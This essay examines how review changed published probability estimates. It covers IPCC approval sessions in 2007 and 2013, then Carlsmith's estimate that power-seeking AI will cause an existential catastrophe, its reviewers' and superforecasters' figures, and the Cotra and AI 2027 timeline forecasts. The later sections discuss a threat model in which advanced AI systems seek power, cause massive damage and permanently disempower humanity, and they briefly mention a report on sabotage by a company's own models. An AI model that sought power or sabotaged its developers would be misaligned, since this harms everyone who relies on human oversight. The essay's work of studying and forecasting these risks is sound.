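The draft of the 2007 physical science summary stated that the increase in greenhouse gases had "very likely" caused most of the observed warming since the mid-twentieth century. The previous report, in 2001, had used "likely". The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 29 January* (2007) records that China and Saudi Arabia proposed "likely", or a qualified version of "very likely", at the approval session in Paris, and that fourteen countries and the lead authors opposed them. The delegates kept "very likely" and added a footnote explaining that "consideration of remaining uncertainty is based on current methodologies".

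The published probability therefore remained above 90%. The footnote gives readers a reason to trust it slightly less, but doesn't indicate how much less. Expected resistance to "extremely likely" could have had a larger effect earlier, if it led the authors to choose "very likely" for the draft. The meeting record begins with the draft, so it cannot rule this out.

Delegates disputed other likelihood statements in Paris and, two months later, at the session for the impacts summary in Brussels.

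| Statement in the draft | Change requested | Approved text |
|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gases "very likely" caused most recent warming | Weaker term (China, Saudi Arabia) | "Very likely", with a footnote |
| Human influence on the planet's energy balance "likely" at least five times the sun's | Delete the comparison (China, Saudi Arabia) | Comparison deleted |
| An abrupt transition in the Atlantic's overturning circulation "very unlikely" this century | "Unlikely" (Germany) | "Very unlikely" |
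| Doubling carbon dioxide could cause substantially more than 4.5°C of warming | Give a probability (Belgium) | No probability given |
| Climate change is affecting many natural systems, with "very high confidence" | "High confidence" (China, Saudi Arabia) | No confidence level |

Germany and Belgium wanted to give dangerous outcomes more prominence, but the authors resisted them too, explaining that their estimate for the ocean circulation was well below one in ten and that they had tried to calculate a probability for very high warming but could not. In these five disputes, no government got the authors to replace one likelihood or confidence term with another, and the only two changes were deletions.

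The solar comparison shows how a deletion can deprive readers of information even when nobody has refuted the statement. The best estimates of the two influences were 1.6 and 0.12 watts per square metre, a ratio of about 13. When Japan asked why the draft said five times rather than ten, the authors answered that five allowed for the uncertainty in both numbers. China and Saudi Arabia argued that the confidence levels of the two estimates could not be compared. Late on the last night, with still no agreement, co-chair Susan Solomon proposed removing the sentence. Readers could still divide one estimate by the other, but they would have no probability for the result.

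### The missing confidence level

In Brussels, the draft stated with "very high confidence" that regional climate changes were affecting many natural systems. China, supported by Saudi Arabia, wanted "high confidence". According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–6 April 2007* (2007), the lead authors defended their wording, arguing that several independent lines of evidence, each deserving high confidence, together justify more. Their argument works arithmetically if the lines are independent. Starting from even odds, one line of evidence that gives an 80% probability raises the odds to 4 to 1, and a second, independent line of the same strength raises them to 16 to 1, or about 94%, which is in the "very high" range.

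China replied that scientists in its delegation disagreed. The authors called the challenge unprecedented and asked the meeting to record their formal protest and, if it removed the word "very", to add a footnote giving their view. The United States then suggested deleting the confidence level altogether. The approved text has neither a confidence level nor a footnote.

Each side could block the other's preferred wording, so the approved sentence gave no probability rather than a compromise one. Two co-authors can settle on a number between their estimates, but an IPCC session has to choose among a few terms, and the authors would not accept one they thought wrong. It is hard to say whether the change weakened the statement. In the approved sentence, observational evidence "shows" that many natural systems are being affected, and a reader who never saw the draft could take that as a plain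 statement of fact.

Time pressure also affected the text. Delegates did not reach the last two sections until after 10 p.m. on the final scheduled day, and finished at 10 a.m. the next day. Fox News' *Scientists* quoted the co-chair, Martin Parry, as saying that some parts were cut because there was not enough time to work through them. A deadline gives more bargaining power to whoever is most willing to leave without a text, but it can also lead to the loss of passages that nobody strongly opposed.

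DeSmog, a website that campaigns against what it sees as misinformation about climate change, published extracts from the draft and approved impacts summaries side by side. In at least a dozen cases, the approved summary has "projected", which has no defined probability, where the draft had a likelihood term. For example, a decline in the water stored in glaciers and snow was "very likely" in the draft and "projected" in the approved summary. The comparison may leave out confidence ratings printed beside the approved sentences. One row also pairs a draft sentence about Australia with an approved sentence about Asia.

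Other changes kept the likelihood or confidence term and altered the claim attached to it:

- In the draft, roughly 20–30% of species were "likely" to be at high risk of irreversible extinction above 1.5–2.5°C of warming. In the approved text, the same share of the species assessed so far is "likely" to be at increased risk.
- The draft gave "medium confidence" that warming of more than 1–2°C would commit both great ice sheets to partial melting. The approved text keeps "medium confidence", but gives a range of 1–4°C and adds "possibly" before the West Antarctic sheet.
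- Impacts that were "very likely" to increase became "very likely" to change. The draft also rated this finding "high confidence", a rating that the approved sentence in the comparison lacks.

Counting only likelihood terms would show no difference in any of these three sentences. Most of the changes in the comparison soften the text, but some strengthen it. An increase in the frequency of heavy rainfall events went from "likely" to "very likely", which matched the conclusion in the physical science summary from Paris. The approved text on the ice sheets also added "or more" to the possible sea-level rise of 4–6 metres.

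By Mach and colleagues' count, the authors and delegates removed nearly half as many words as they added to the Brussels summary, but at most about a sixth as many in the other three summaries approved in 2007. Brussels was therefore unusual, and conclusions from it should not be extended to the IPCC's ordinary sessions.

### The probability figure

Andrew Weaver, a Canadian climate scientist who worked on the 2007 chapter on global projections, gave Canadian members of parliament a very different account of approval. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, he said that governments had not changed any of the chapter's statements. The chapter team had submitted a figure showing how probability distributions for warming evolved through the century. The session in Paris kept it and added a table of results and a simpler chart, which Weaver said was easier to understand.

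The meeting record supports his account of the chart. The Netherlands, supported by four other countries, asked for a figure to accompany the warming projections, and Italy presented one on the last night. In this case, review made the forecast easier to read without changing it.

But the record also shows that delegates considered how the numbers would look. The 2001 report had projected warming of 1.4–5.8°C by the end of the century. The new best estimates ranged from 1.8°C to 4.0°C, depending on emissions, and the "likely" ranges around them extended from 1.1°C to 6.4°C. Delegates worried that journalists who saw only the best estimates would think the problem had become less serious. The approved text gives both and adds that the new projections are broadly consistent with the old ones. The estimates did not change, but concern about how people would react to them influenced which ones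 readers would notice.

### The 2013 carbon budget

In its next physical science report, the IPCC gave governments a probability statement closely tied to emissions negotiations. Warming is nearly proportional to the total carbon dioxide people have ever emitted, so a temperature limit implies an emissions budget. In the approved 2013 summary, the budget for a better than 66% chance of staying below 2°C is about 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon if carbon dioxide were the only influence, and about 790 billion after allowing for other influences such as methane. People had already emitted roughly 515 billion by 2011.

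*Changing climate change*, a study based partly on interviews with IPCC authors, describes how the budget got into the summary. China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed the reference to cumulative emissions when governments met in September 2013, and by some accounts it was the last part of the text the session approved. One objection was that a figure relating carbon dioxide to temperature ignored the other greenhouse gases.

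Rumours and comments on earlier drafts had warned the authors that some governments disliked the idea, so they had checked that each sentence in the chapter had support. The summary's passage on cumulative emissions grew from 145 words in the government draft to 275 in the approved version.

On this evidence, opposition made the text longer and better defended but did not remove the budget. The effects of the warning are harder to identify. The authors might have done the same checking without it, or it might have led them to drop a bolder claim they knew they could not defend in the session. Comparing the government draft with the approved text would not reveal either possibility, because the authors responded to their critics before that draft existed.

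### The "least drama" argument

These cases show governments pushing in both directions, but climate scientists and their critics disagree about the overall effect on the forecasts. In a 2013 paper, Brysse and colleagues argued that scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama", understating what the evidence supports because of norms of restraint and fear of being called alarmist. The climate scientist James Hansen had made a similar argument in 2007 about "scientific reticence" on sea level. *A simple climate change model for the concerned public* adds that a very large group of authors will avoid public disagreement by leaving out high estimates, and that underestimates harm a scientist's reputation less than overestimates.

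Sea level is the most important case. The IPCC's 2001 report projected a rise of up to 0.88 metres by 2100. The 2007 report's range ended at 0.59 metres, mainly because it left out changes in ice-sheet flow that models could not yet represent. In a 2012 study based on interviews and documents, O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer traced how IPCC authors had reached a consensus on the West Antarctic ice sheet in 2001 and lost it by 2007. New observations had made them less certain, and so had the way the IPCC selected authors and organised their work. The 2007 report therefore contained no projection for that ice sheet. The top of the range rose to 0.98 metres in the 2013 report and 1.01 metres in 2021. These comparisons are rough because the base years and methods differ between reports.

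Government review in 2007 partly made up for the omission of the full effects of ice flow from the sea-level range, though it had not caused that omission. In Paris, the authors told delegates they were frustrated at being unable to include these effects. Germany stressed how much Greenland and Antarctica might contribute, and the United Kingdom proposed a sentence stating that the models left the effects out. The published range stayed the same, but the approved text shows that it was incomplete and warns that ice flow could increase future sea-level rise.

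Sea-level measurements also provide some evidence for the "least drama" argument. In 2007, Rahmstorf and colleagues reported that satellites had measured a rise of about 3.3 millimetres a year since 1993, while the IPCC's central projection from 2001 had been below 2 millimetres a year. Fourteen years is a short period for a slow and variable process, but the projection was too low, as the argument implies.

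Surveys of experts outside the IPCC process suggest the same bias. Horton and colleagues (2014) surveyed 90 sea-level researchers, whose typical "likely" range for 2100 under high emissions was 0.7–1.2 metres, compared with the IPCC's 0.52–0.98 metres. In a survey of 22 ice-sheet specialists, Bamber and colleagues (2019) found at least a 5% chance that sea level would rise by more than two metres by 2100 with strong warming. Two metres is more than twice the top of the IPCC's 2013 range, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The IPCC's "likely" range leaves up to a third of the probability outside it, so its top is a much less extreme value.

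The difference between the surveys and the IPCC has several possible causes. The respondents answered privately and did not have to agree on a text, so any reluctance to sound alarming had less effect on them. They could also rely on hunches about ice sheets, whereas IPCC authors have to base their projections on published literature. Researchers who think a large rise is possible may also be more willing to answer such a survey. The outcome will not be known until 2100, so nobody can yet tell whether the IPCC was too cautious or the respondents too alarmed.

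### Summaries more severe than their source

Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa (2026), in *Divergence in Climate Change Communication*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. For all six IPCC assessments from 1990 to 2023, they compared the Summary for Policymakers with the Technical Summary, a longer document that governments do not approve line by line, and newspaper articles with the Summary for Policymakers. They used language models to score about 114,000 matched pairs of claims. The Summary for Policymakers leaned toward the more severe end of the Technical Summary, and newspapers leaned toward the more severe end of the Summary for Policymakers, but both stayed within the IPCC's accepted scientific ranges.

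According to Pielke's *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?*, each pair of texts receives a score from −2 to +2, depending on whether the second text emphasises the lower or the upper end of the range in the first. From Technical Summary to Summary for Policymakers, the average score ranged from 4% to 13% of the maximum and was highest in the 2007 assessment. If every claim either moved up one step or stayed where it was, an average of 13% would mean that about a quarter of the claims moved up, and 4% would mean that about one in twelve did.

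Most of the shift came from emphasising the larger magnitudes in a range, such as changing a rise of "0.3–1.0 metres" to "up to 1.0 metres". Omitting expressions of uncertainty contributed less, and choosing the worst emissions scenarios contributed almost nothing. Pielke, who has long criticised the IPCC's reliance on extreme scenarios, thinks the last result doesn't account for scenarios already built into the Technical Summary's ranges.

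Galiani and colleagues used three language models from different companies, and the results from all three went in the same direction, although one model gave consistently lower scores. A quirk of a single model is therefore an unlikely explanation. But all three could share a bias, such as a tendency to score shorter, blunter sentences as more severe, which would affect the results because summaries are by design shorter and blunter than their sources.

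Galiani and colleagues do not refute the claim that climate scientists underplay their findings, although Pielke concludes that their study "comprehensively refutes" it. The "least drama" argument made by Brysse and colleagues concerns the distance between the IPCC's projections and what the evidence supports or what later happens, whereas Galiani and colleagues measure the distance between two IPCC documents. Suppose that sea level will eventually rise by 1.0 metres, the Technical Summary gives a range of 0.2–0.6 metres, and the Summary for Policymakers mentions only "up to 0.6 metres". The Summary for Policymakers is more severe than the Technical Summary, but both are too low.

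Neither comparison isolates the effect of reviewers. Projections can fall short of outcomes because authors were cautious, because reviewers asked for caution, or because the models lacked some of the physics, as they did for ice flow in 2007. Authors also write the first draft of the Summary for Policymakers, choosing which findings to include before any government has commented. The shift that Galiani and colleagues measure therefore combines those choices, the changes authors made in response to comments, and the changes made in the approval session.

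Governments softened many sentences of the 2007 impacts summary when they approved it in Brussels, yet the summaries of that assessment had the largest shift toward severity in the study. If the impacts summary shared in that shift, its draft must have been considerably more severe than the Technical Summary before governments softened it. Comparing only the Technical Summary with the approved summary would therefore attribute to governments a shift that they had reduced.

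Scoring the government draft as well would separate the authors' choices from the effects of final government review. Mach and colleagues had those drafts for all eight summaries from 2007 and 2013–14, so researchers could measure the changes between the Technical Summary and the government draft, and between that draft and the approved text. The first set of changes would show what the authors chose to emphasise, including anything they did to satisfy earlier reviewers, and the second would show the combined effect of the governments' last written comments and the approval session.

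## The reviewers of Carlsmith's estimate of AI risk

In April 2021 Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, released a draft report that put the probability of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%. Open Philanthropy then asked outsiders to review it. The reviewers' probabilities and Carlsmith's later estimate are public. Carlsmith (2021) also thanks 22 people in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* for input on earlier stages of the project, so the 5% may already reflect some of their views, though their influence is harder to trace.

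### Six premises and their product

Carlsmith loosely defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. He is concerned with AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans. He calls them APS systems, for advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. He worries that such systems would seek power because power helps with almost any goal.

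| Premise | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| Timelines: by 2070, APS systems are possible and affordable to build | 65% |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Alignment difficulty: safe APS systems are much harder to build than ones that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| High-impact failures: some deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
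| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| Catastrophe: the loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Each probability assumes that the premises above it are true, so Carlsmith could multiply them:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051

Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two to his estimate for scenarios that do not fit the premises. He warned readers to treat the result as tentative. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and his low and high guesses for the premises gave overall estimates from about 1% to about 40%.

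### Twelve public reviews

Carlsmith's *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021) lists twelve reviewers who let him publish their comments. Four are philosophers (Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace). Two are anonymous, a software engineer on an AI research team and an academic computer scientist. Most of the rest had worked on AI safety, AI governance or forecasting. A thirteenth reviewer, an economist, declined to publish in this format. Ben Garfinkel and Nate Soares had also given input before the release. Soares, who led a research institute long worried about extinction from AI, set out his objections in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021).

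| Reviewer | Probability of catastrophe by 2070 | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 0.00002% | The case that AI systems would seek power needs more argument, and permanent disempowerment is doubtful |
| Anonymous computer scientist | below 0.001% | The report neglects the links between misaligned AI and human misuse of AI |
| Garfinkel | 0.4% | Advanced AI will take longer, and selecting systems that do not seek power may be easy |
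| Aschenbrenner | 0.5% | Advanced AI will take longer, and people could correct failures fairly easily |
| Wallace | 2% | Anyone able to build such systems will probably understand their goals |
| Anonymous engineer | 2% | Early accidents will prompt people to prevent large ones |
| Tarsney | 3.5% | People are somewhat more likely to avoid high-impact failures |
| Nanda | 9% | The report treats developers as rational and says too little about their biases |
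| Levinstein | 12% | The report says too little about aligned AI systems that could oppose misaligned ones |
| Lifland | 30% | The report asks how catastrophe happens instead of what safety requires |
| Kokotajlo | 65% | Advanced AI will come soon, and useful warnings may not |
| Soares | above 77% | Advanced AI will come soon, the world will respond badly, and the method lowers the answer |

The highest figure is nearly four million times the lowest. Seven of the twelve reviewers were below Carlsmith's 5% and five above it.

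### What pooling would have produced

Carlsmith did not combine the reviewers' estimates with his own. The table shows what his headline estimate would have been if he had, with "above 77%" counted as 77% and "below 0.001%" as 0.001%.

| Method | Twelve reviewers | Reviewers and Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 2.75% | 3.5% |
| Average of log-odds | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| Direct average | 17% | 16% |

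Replacing Carlsmith's headline estimate with the reviewers' median or average of log-odds would have lowered it, while using their direct average would have more than tripled it. Soares's and Kokotajlo's estimates together make up 70% of the direct average. The average of log-odds is sensitive to very low estimates, and it rises from 1.3% to 3.4% without Thorstad's one in five million. Thorstad's exact figure deserves little trust, since he later called it too generous and doubted that anyone could usefully estimate the risk. The median, about 3%, depends on neither extreme, so it is probably the fairest single summary of the reviewers' estimates.

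Counting some quick figures that Soares gave for all six premises, the reviewers' median probabilities for the premises are 70%, 80%, 65%, 72.5%, 57% and 90%. Multiplying these gives 13.5%, almost five times the 2.75% median of the reviewers' totals. The results differ because one low probability makes a reviewer's total small, and the reviewers gave low probabilities to different premises. Wallace gave 10% for timelines, Garfinkel 15% for alignment difficulty and the anonymous engineer 10% for high-impact failures. Carlsmith could therefore have deferred to the same twelve people and published either figure, depending on how he combined their estimates.

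### Twenty-one superforecasters

In September 2022, the forecasting company Good Judgment collected reviews of the report from 21 superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records on scored forecasting questions. It classed ten of them as AI experts. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports that another funder started the project and Open Philanthropy took over the costs. The superforecasters first worked alone. Good Judgment then moved the questions to a platform where they could challenge one another and other superforecasters could join. It reopened the questions for a last update in May 2023.

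| | Carlsmith | Reviewers' median | Superforecasters' median, working alone | Superforecasters' median, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 70% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 65% | 50% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 72.5% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 57% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 90% | 76.5% | 40% |
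| Overall | 5% | 2.75% | 0.3% | 1% |

Between the two rounds, the overall median rose from 0.3% to 1%, while the product of the six medians fell from 0.9% to 0.2%. Neither change can be attributed entirely to the discussion, because the later group included new people and companies released much more capable AI models, including GPT-4, between the rounds.

The log-odds for the first round can't be averaged because one superforecaster gave a probability of zero, whose log-odds are minus infinity. Here, too, the forecasts varied widely around the median. Five of the 21 gave totals of 5% or more, and another answered "20% or around 0%".

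### Why the two panels differ

The reviewers' median was about nine times the superforecasters' first median and nearly three times their last one. Open Philanthropy, which funds work on AI risk, may have chosen reviewers who already worried about it. Carlsmith has the same concern about his own circle, which he describes as "*heavily* selected" for concern about AI. But the most worried reviewers, Soares, Kokotajlo and Lifland, do not account for the gap, since the median without them is still 2%. Selection for interest in the subject may matter more, because even a sceptical reviewer of a report like this probably thinks AI risk is worth their time. Data from these twelve reviewers alone cannot measure that effect.

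The panels may also have differed in how much they knew about AI. If knowing more made people more worried, the superforecasters whom Good Judgment classed as AI experts should have given higher totals than the others. Their median was lower, at 0.15%, compared with 0.35% for the eight non-experts who gave a single figure. The groups are small and the "AI expert" label is broad, but this is some evidence that the superforecasters' low estimates did not come from knowing too little about AI.

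The panels disagreed mainly about the last three premises. The medians for those premises multiply to 37% for the reviewers and 3% for the superforecasters working alone, while the products for the first three are 36% and 29%. The superforecasters largely agreed with the reviewers about when powerful AI would arrive and how hard it would be to align, but they expected people to contain the damage. Technical knowledge of AI helps only partly with that judgement, which also depends on how governments and companies behave under threat. That subject is closer to the questions on which superforecasters earned their records. Carlsmith considers the last premise largely a matter of ethics rather than forecasting, so he saw less reason to defer to the superforecasters on it.

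*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* later compared worried and sceptical forecasters. Progress in many AI capabilities and the near-term economic effects of AI did not seem to be strong reasons for their disagreement. The two groups would mostly have changed their minds in response to different things, so sharing what each side knew might not have closed the gap. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% probability to an AI-driven event causing many deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Superforecasters may therefore expect serious harm from AI and still doubt that it would end in human disempowerment.

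The draft's framing is a poor explanation for a difference between the panels, because both worked through the same six premises in almost identical surveys. The superforecasters' survey had one extra question, which asked whether multiplying the premises' probabilities gave a different answer from estimating the probability of catastrophe directly. If that question had any effect, it should have raised their totals. The framing could still have moved both panels' estimates in the same direction, and comparing the panels would not reveal that shift.

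The reviewers' answers show slight signs of anchoring on the draft's numbers. Of the eleven who filled in the survey premise by premise, four gave exactly 80% for the premise about incentives, as Carlsmith had, while only one of the 21 superforecasters did. Aschenbrenner matched Carlsmith on three of the six premises. But reviewers may have repeated a number because they had no objection to it, and many people would choose 80% without seeing the draft.

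### Multiplying many stages

Soares and Lifland both argued that the structure of the report lowers its estimate. Soares considered a forecaster who gives each step about 50% in order to look reasonably uncertain. Whatever the argument is about, six steps then produce 1 in 64, or 1.6%, and three steps produce 1 in 8, or 12.5%. Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy. Carlsmith's 5% falls between these two figures, which made Soares suspect that it came from the method.

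The mistake is to set the probabilities of the later steps too low. Suppose powerful AI systems have been built, have proved hard to align and have caused a trillion dollars of damage. Those facts would suggest that the pessimists understood the situation well, so the chance of the next step should be much higher than it looks from today. A forecaster who does not fully imagine living in that world will keep giving 40% or 60%. Small underestimates compound, so adding ten percentage points to each of Carlsmith's first five premises would have raised his total from 5% to 12%.

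Carlsmith had anticipated the objection that multiplying the probabilities of six premises makes catastrophe look too unlikely. An appendix to his report compresses the argument into three premises with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again give about 5%. It also restates the argument as a list of ways to avoid catastrophe, with a 95% chance that at least one works. He conceded that this was only a start, since he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises. Soares replied that the restated version did not help, because listing alternatives, any one of which is enough, raises the estimated chance of survival just as listing requirements lowers the estimated chance of catastrophe. A fairer check would list the requirements for survival. As an illustration, not his own estimate, Soares supposed that survival requires 20 years of preparation (50%), an easy alignment problem (75%)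 and a competent research culture (60%), which gives a 22.5% chance of survival.

Carlsmith answered that some conclusions do require many things to happen. The chance of being struck by lightning during a shark attack shortly after winning the lottery should be tiny, and merging the steps would only hide why. He thought three premises were close to the minimum for this argument, since AI has to arrive, alignment has to be a problem, and people have to fail to solve it. He also objected that Soares's chain of conditions for survival assumes its own conclusion, because humanity might survive even if not all three were met. He is right about this last point, but it also applies to his own argument. His report acknowledges that catastrophe could happen even if some of its premises were false, so the product of his probabilities is a lower bound.

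Lifland made a different objection in his review, published in October 2022. He thought the report led its author, reviewers and readers to ask whether some particular AI system would take power from humanity, when they should ask what would ensure that nobody anywhere deploys such a system. He compared this to a strategy board game, in which players ask what position would make them confident of winning. Suppose 20 developers each have an independent 3% chance of deploying such a system. The chance that at least one of them does so is 46%, but a reader who pictures one developer thinks of 3%. For this reason, Lifland believed that probabilities near 100% could be justified for some premises, and that people avoid them because they sound overconfident. His own answers to the six premises gave 30%, and he put the risk of any AI-caused existential catastrophe at 35–40%.

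Carlsmith agreed that the number of developers mattered and that the report could have stressed it more. He resisted organising the whole estimate around good outcomes, because the estimate would then have to cover human misuse of AI, disappointing futures and catastrophes unrelated to AI. Lifland answered that a forecaster could ask which situations are stable enough to prevent catastrophe without asking which are ideal.

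The reviewers' numbers allow a limited test of whether multiplying lowers people's estimates. Most people in both panels gave a total that matches the product of their own premises, so their totals provide no independent check. Leaving aside a superforecaster who answered for two definitions, six people gave a total clearly different from their product, and five of those totals were higher. Kokotajlo's premises multiply to 44%, but he gave 65%. One superforecaster's premises multiply to 0.4%, but the total was 15%. These totals support Soares and Lifland, but people who distrust the method are the most likely to override it, so they are weak evidence about everyone else. A randomised trial could settle this by asking half of a panel for a direct estimate before they saw any premises.

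### How 5% became more than 10%

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to the report putting his estimate above 10%, but he didn't change the original calculation or give new probabilities for the premises. Companies now spend billions of dollars a year building AI agents, and some critics think his 80% probability that there would be strong incentives to build them was plainly too low. But even if Carlsmith had become certain of both the incentives and the timelines, his other four probabilities would have multiplied to only 9.9%. He must have become more pessimistic about at least one of those four premises, or about scenarios that the six premises don't cover.

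Carlsmith describes the same arithmetic in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). Soon after the release, he noticed that 5% overall and 65% for timelines implied a risk of only about 8% once powerful AI systems existed. When he tried to imagine facing machines that surpassed people in science, strategy and persuasion, he found that he would not be 92% confident that things would turn out well. Critics of the six stages recommended this kind of direct estimate, but he presents it as a check on his own beliefs, not as a reviewer's argument.

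Others had made similar points to him. When he posted the draft on a public forum, a commenter objected that a 5% estimate meant 95% confidence that no such disaster would happen by 2070, which seemed far too high. The same commenter believed that most AI safety researchers at five leading organisations put the long-run risk above 10%. Carlsmith replied that this did not match his own evidence. His estimate later moved toward the commenter's. He may have learned from the criticism, followed other people's views, or reached the new estimate on his own.

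One exchange with Soares is closer to evidence of influence. Soares thought that an AI system able to cause a trillion dollars of damage could probably go on to disempower humanity. Carlsmith was sympathetic and wrote that he had "been thinking for a bit" about raising the probability of the disempowerment premise for this reason, which suggests the idea was not new to him. With the other premises unchanged, he would have had to raise it from 40% to 78% for his overall estimate to reach 10%. He never said whether he raised it.

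The dates rule out some other influences on Carlsmith's revision. Good Judgment collected the superforecasters' answers after May 2022, and the reviews by Lifland and Levinstein became public later still. His essay describes how ChatGPT and its successors made the risk feel more real, but those models came out after the note. Carlsmith moved away from the median (2%) and log-odds average (0.7%) of the ten reviews published in December 2021, but toward their arithmetic mean (16%).

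Reviews may have affected the text of Carlsmith's report more than its headline estimate, which stayed at 5%. Soares suspected that Carlsmith had added the appendix in response to criticism of an earlier draft. In the forum discussion, Carlsmith gave his range as 0.1% to 40% and told a commenter that he might revise the report to draw more attention to the higher end. In the later version, he gives the range as 1% to 40% and writes that variation toward higher risk may be especially worrying.

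After seeing the superforecasters' results, Carlsmith wrote that he had lowered his estimate somewhat, but not by a lot, because their written arguments had not moved him much, he was unsure how much their record showed about their accuracy on questions decades away, and he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was. He reasoned that higher numbers from them would have made him more worried, so to be consistent he should be at least a little less worried after seeing lower ones. He did not give his new estimate.

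## Other commissioned AI timeline and risk reports

Carlsmith's reviewers published their own probabilities, which can be compared with his. Similar records are rarely available for other commissioned reports on advanced AI. Readers can usually learn who paid for a report and who had final approval, but not what its numbers were before review. The table covers five examples: Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020); the scenario *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues; a 2025 report on AI in 2030 by the research group Epoch AI; the International AI Safety Report; and a 2025 report by the AI company Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its own models.

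| Report | Funder | Final say over the text | Estimate known to have moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's draft | Open Philanthropy | Cotra | Median from about 2050 to about 2040, two years after release |
| AI 2027 scenario | Survival and Flourishing Fund and one large donor | Its five authors | Authors' medians, before and after release |
| Epoch AI on 2030 | Google DeepMind | Epoch AI | None |
| International AI Safety Report | British government, which runs the secretariat | Chair and writers | Gives no overall probability |
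| Anthropic's sabotage report | Anthropic | Anthropic | None |

### Cotra's forecast for Open Philanthropy

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Open Philanthropy asked Ajeya Cotra, one of its senior researchers, when human-level AI would arrive. An early date would strengthen the case for the foundation's spending on AI safety, but there is no sign that it asked for one. Cotra warned readers that her conclusions were not Open Philanthropy's "institutional view".

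In her 2020 report "Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors", Ajeya Cotra forecast when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, using the human brain and biological evolution as guides, and then when somebody could afford that much. Her median was about 2050.

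Cotra wrote most of the report before July 2020 and posted it as a draft that September after an internal review. She told readers that the numbers were "very much in flux" and that she hadn't fully incorporated the feedback she had received, so the September version doesn't show the reviewers' full influence. In an April 2020 review, quoted in *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, David Roodman mainly criticized the draft's "ecumenical" approach, which gave some weight to each of several rival hypotheses about the computation required. The September version kept this approach.

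The way a forecaster combines such hypotheses can matter more than any single input. Suppose the requirement is near 10³⁰ operations under one hypothesis and near 10³⁶ under another, each with a standard deviation of one power of ten. A forecaster who thinks one of them is right but doesn't know which should expect either about 10³⁰ or about 10³⁶. If she treats them as two noisy measurements of the same quantity and weights them by precision, she gets a narrow range around 10³³, which is very unlikely under either hypothesis.

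In August 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI ten years earlier, to about 2040. She gave it a 15% chance by 2030, a probability she had previously assigned to 2036, and raised the chance by 2036 to 35%. She credited the first of her reasons to conversations with Carl Shulman, Paul Christiano and others, which is unusually direct testimony that other people's arguments moved a forecast. But those conversations had also changed what she was forecasting. In 2020 she had pictured a system able to do almost everything remote workers do, and by 2022 she thought automating most AI research would be enough. Part of the ten-year shift therefore reflects a lower threshold rather than faster expected progress. She also cited new evidence that progress on some benchmarks had been faster than forecasters predicted.

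Review before release did not fix the weakest part of Cotra's Bio Anchors model. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that Cotra came close on spending and the price of computation but badly underestimated algorithmic progress, at 30% a year when the true figure was about 200%. Over five years, algorithms become about four times as efficient at the first rate and 243 times as efficient at the second. Cotra had told readers that she spent less time on this component than on any other, so reviewers could have known to check it closely.

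### What moved before the release of AI 2027

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting nonprofit, released its scenario on 3 April 2025. In the scenario, an American company builds a superhuman coder in early 2027, and far more capable systems follow within months. Lifland and Jurkovic define a superhuman coder as an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. The AI Futures Project gets most of its money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker, and one major individual donor.

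The AI Futures Project's *About Us* says that hundreds of people reviewed the forecast, and it thanks 79 of them by name. The reviewers had no veto, and those named include Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, and Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of claims that human-level AI is close.

The authors did not publish their reviewers' estimates or a log of changes. However, the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives median dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI) from two authors: Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, and Eli Lifland, who wrote much of its timelines research. These forecasts go back to before the first draft.

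| | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, first draft begins | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, release | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

While the two men worked on the draft, the gap between their medians shrank from eleven years to three, mostly because Lifland changed his forecast. He partly attributes one change, from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024, to "spending a bunch of time around people with shorter timelines", though he says he no longer remembers exactly why he changed his mind. In 2021 he had discounted such people's forecasts because he thought those who go into AI safety are selected for expecting AI soon. He made later changes because early versions of the project's own model gave earlier dates than he expected, and because AI systems did better than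 he had guessed on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks.

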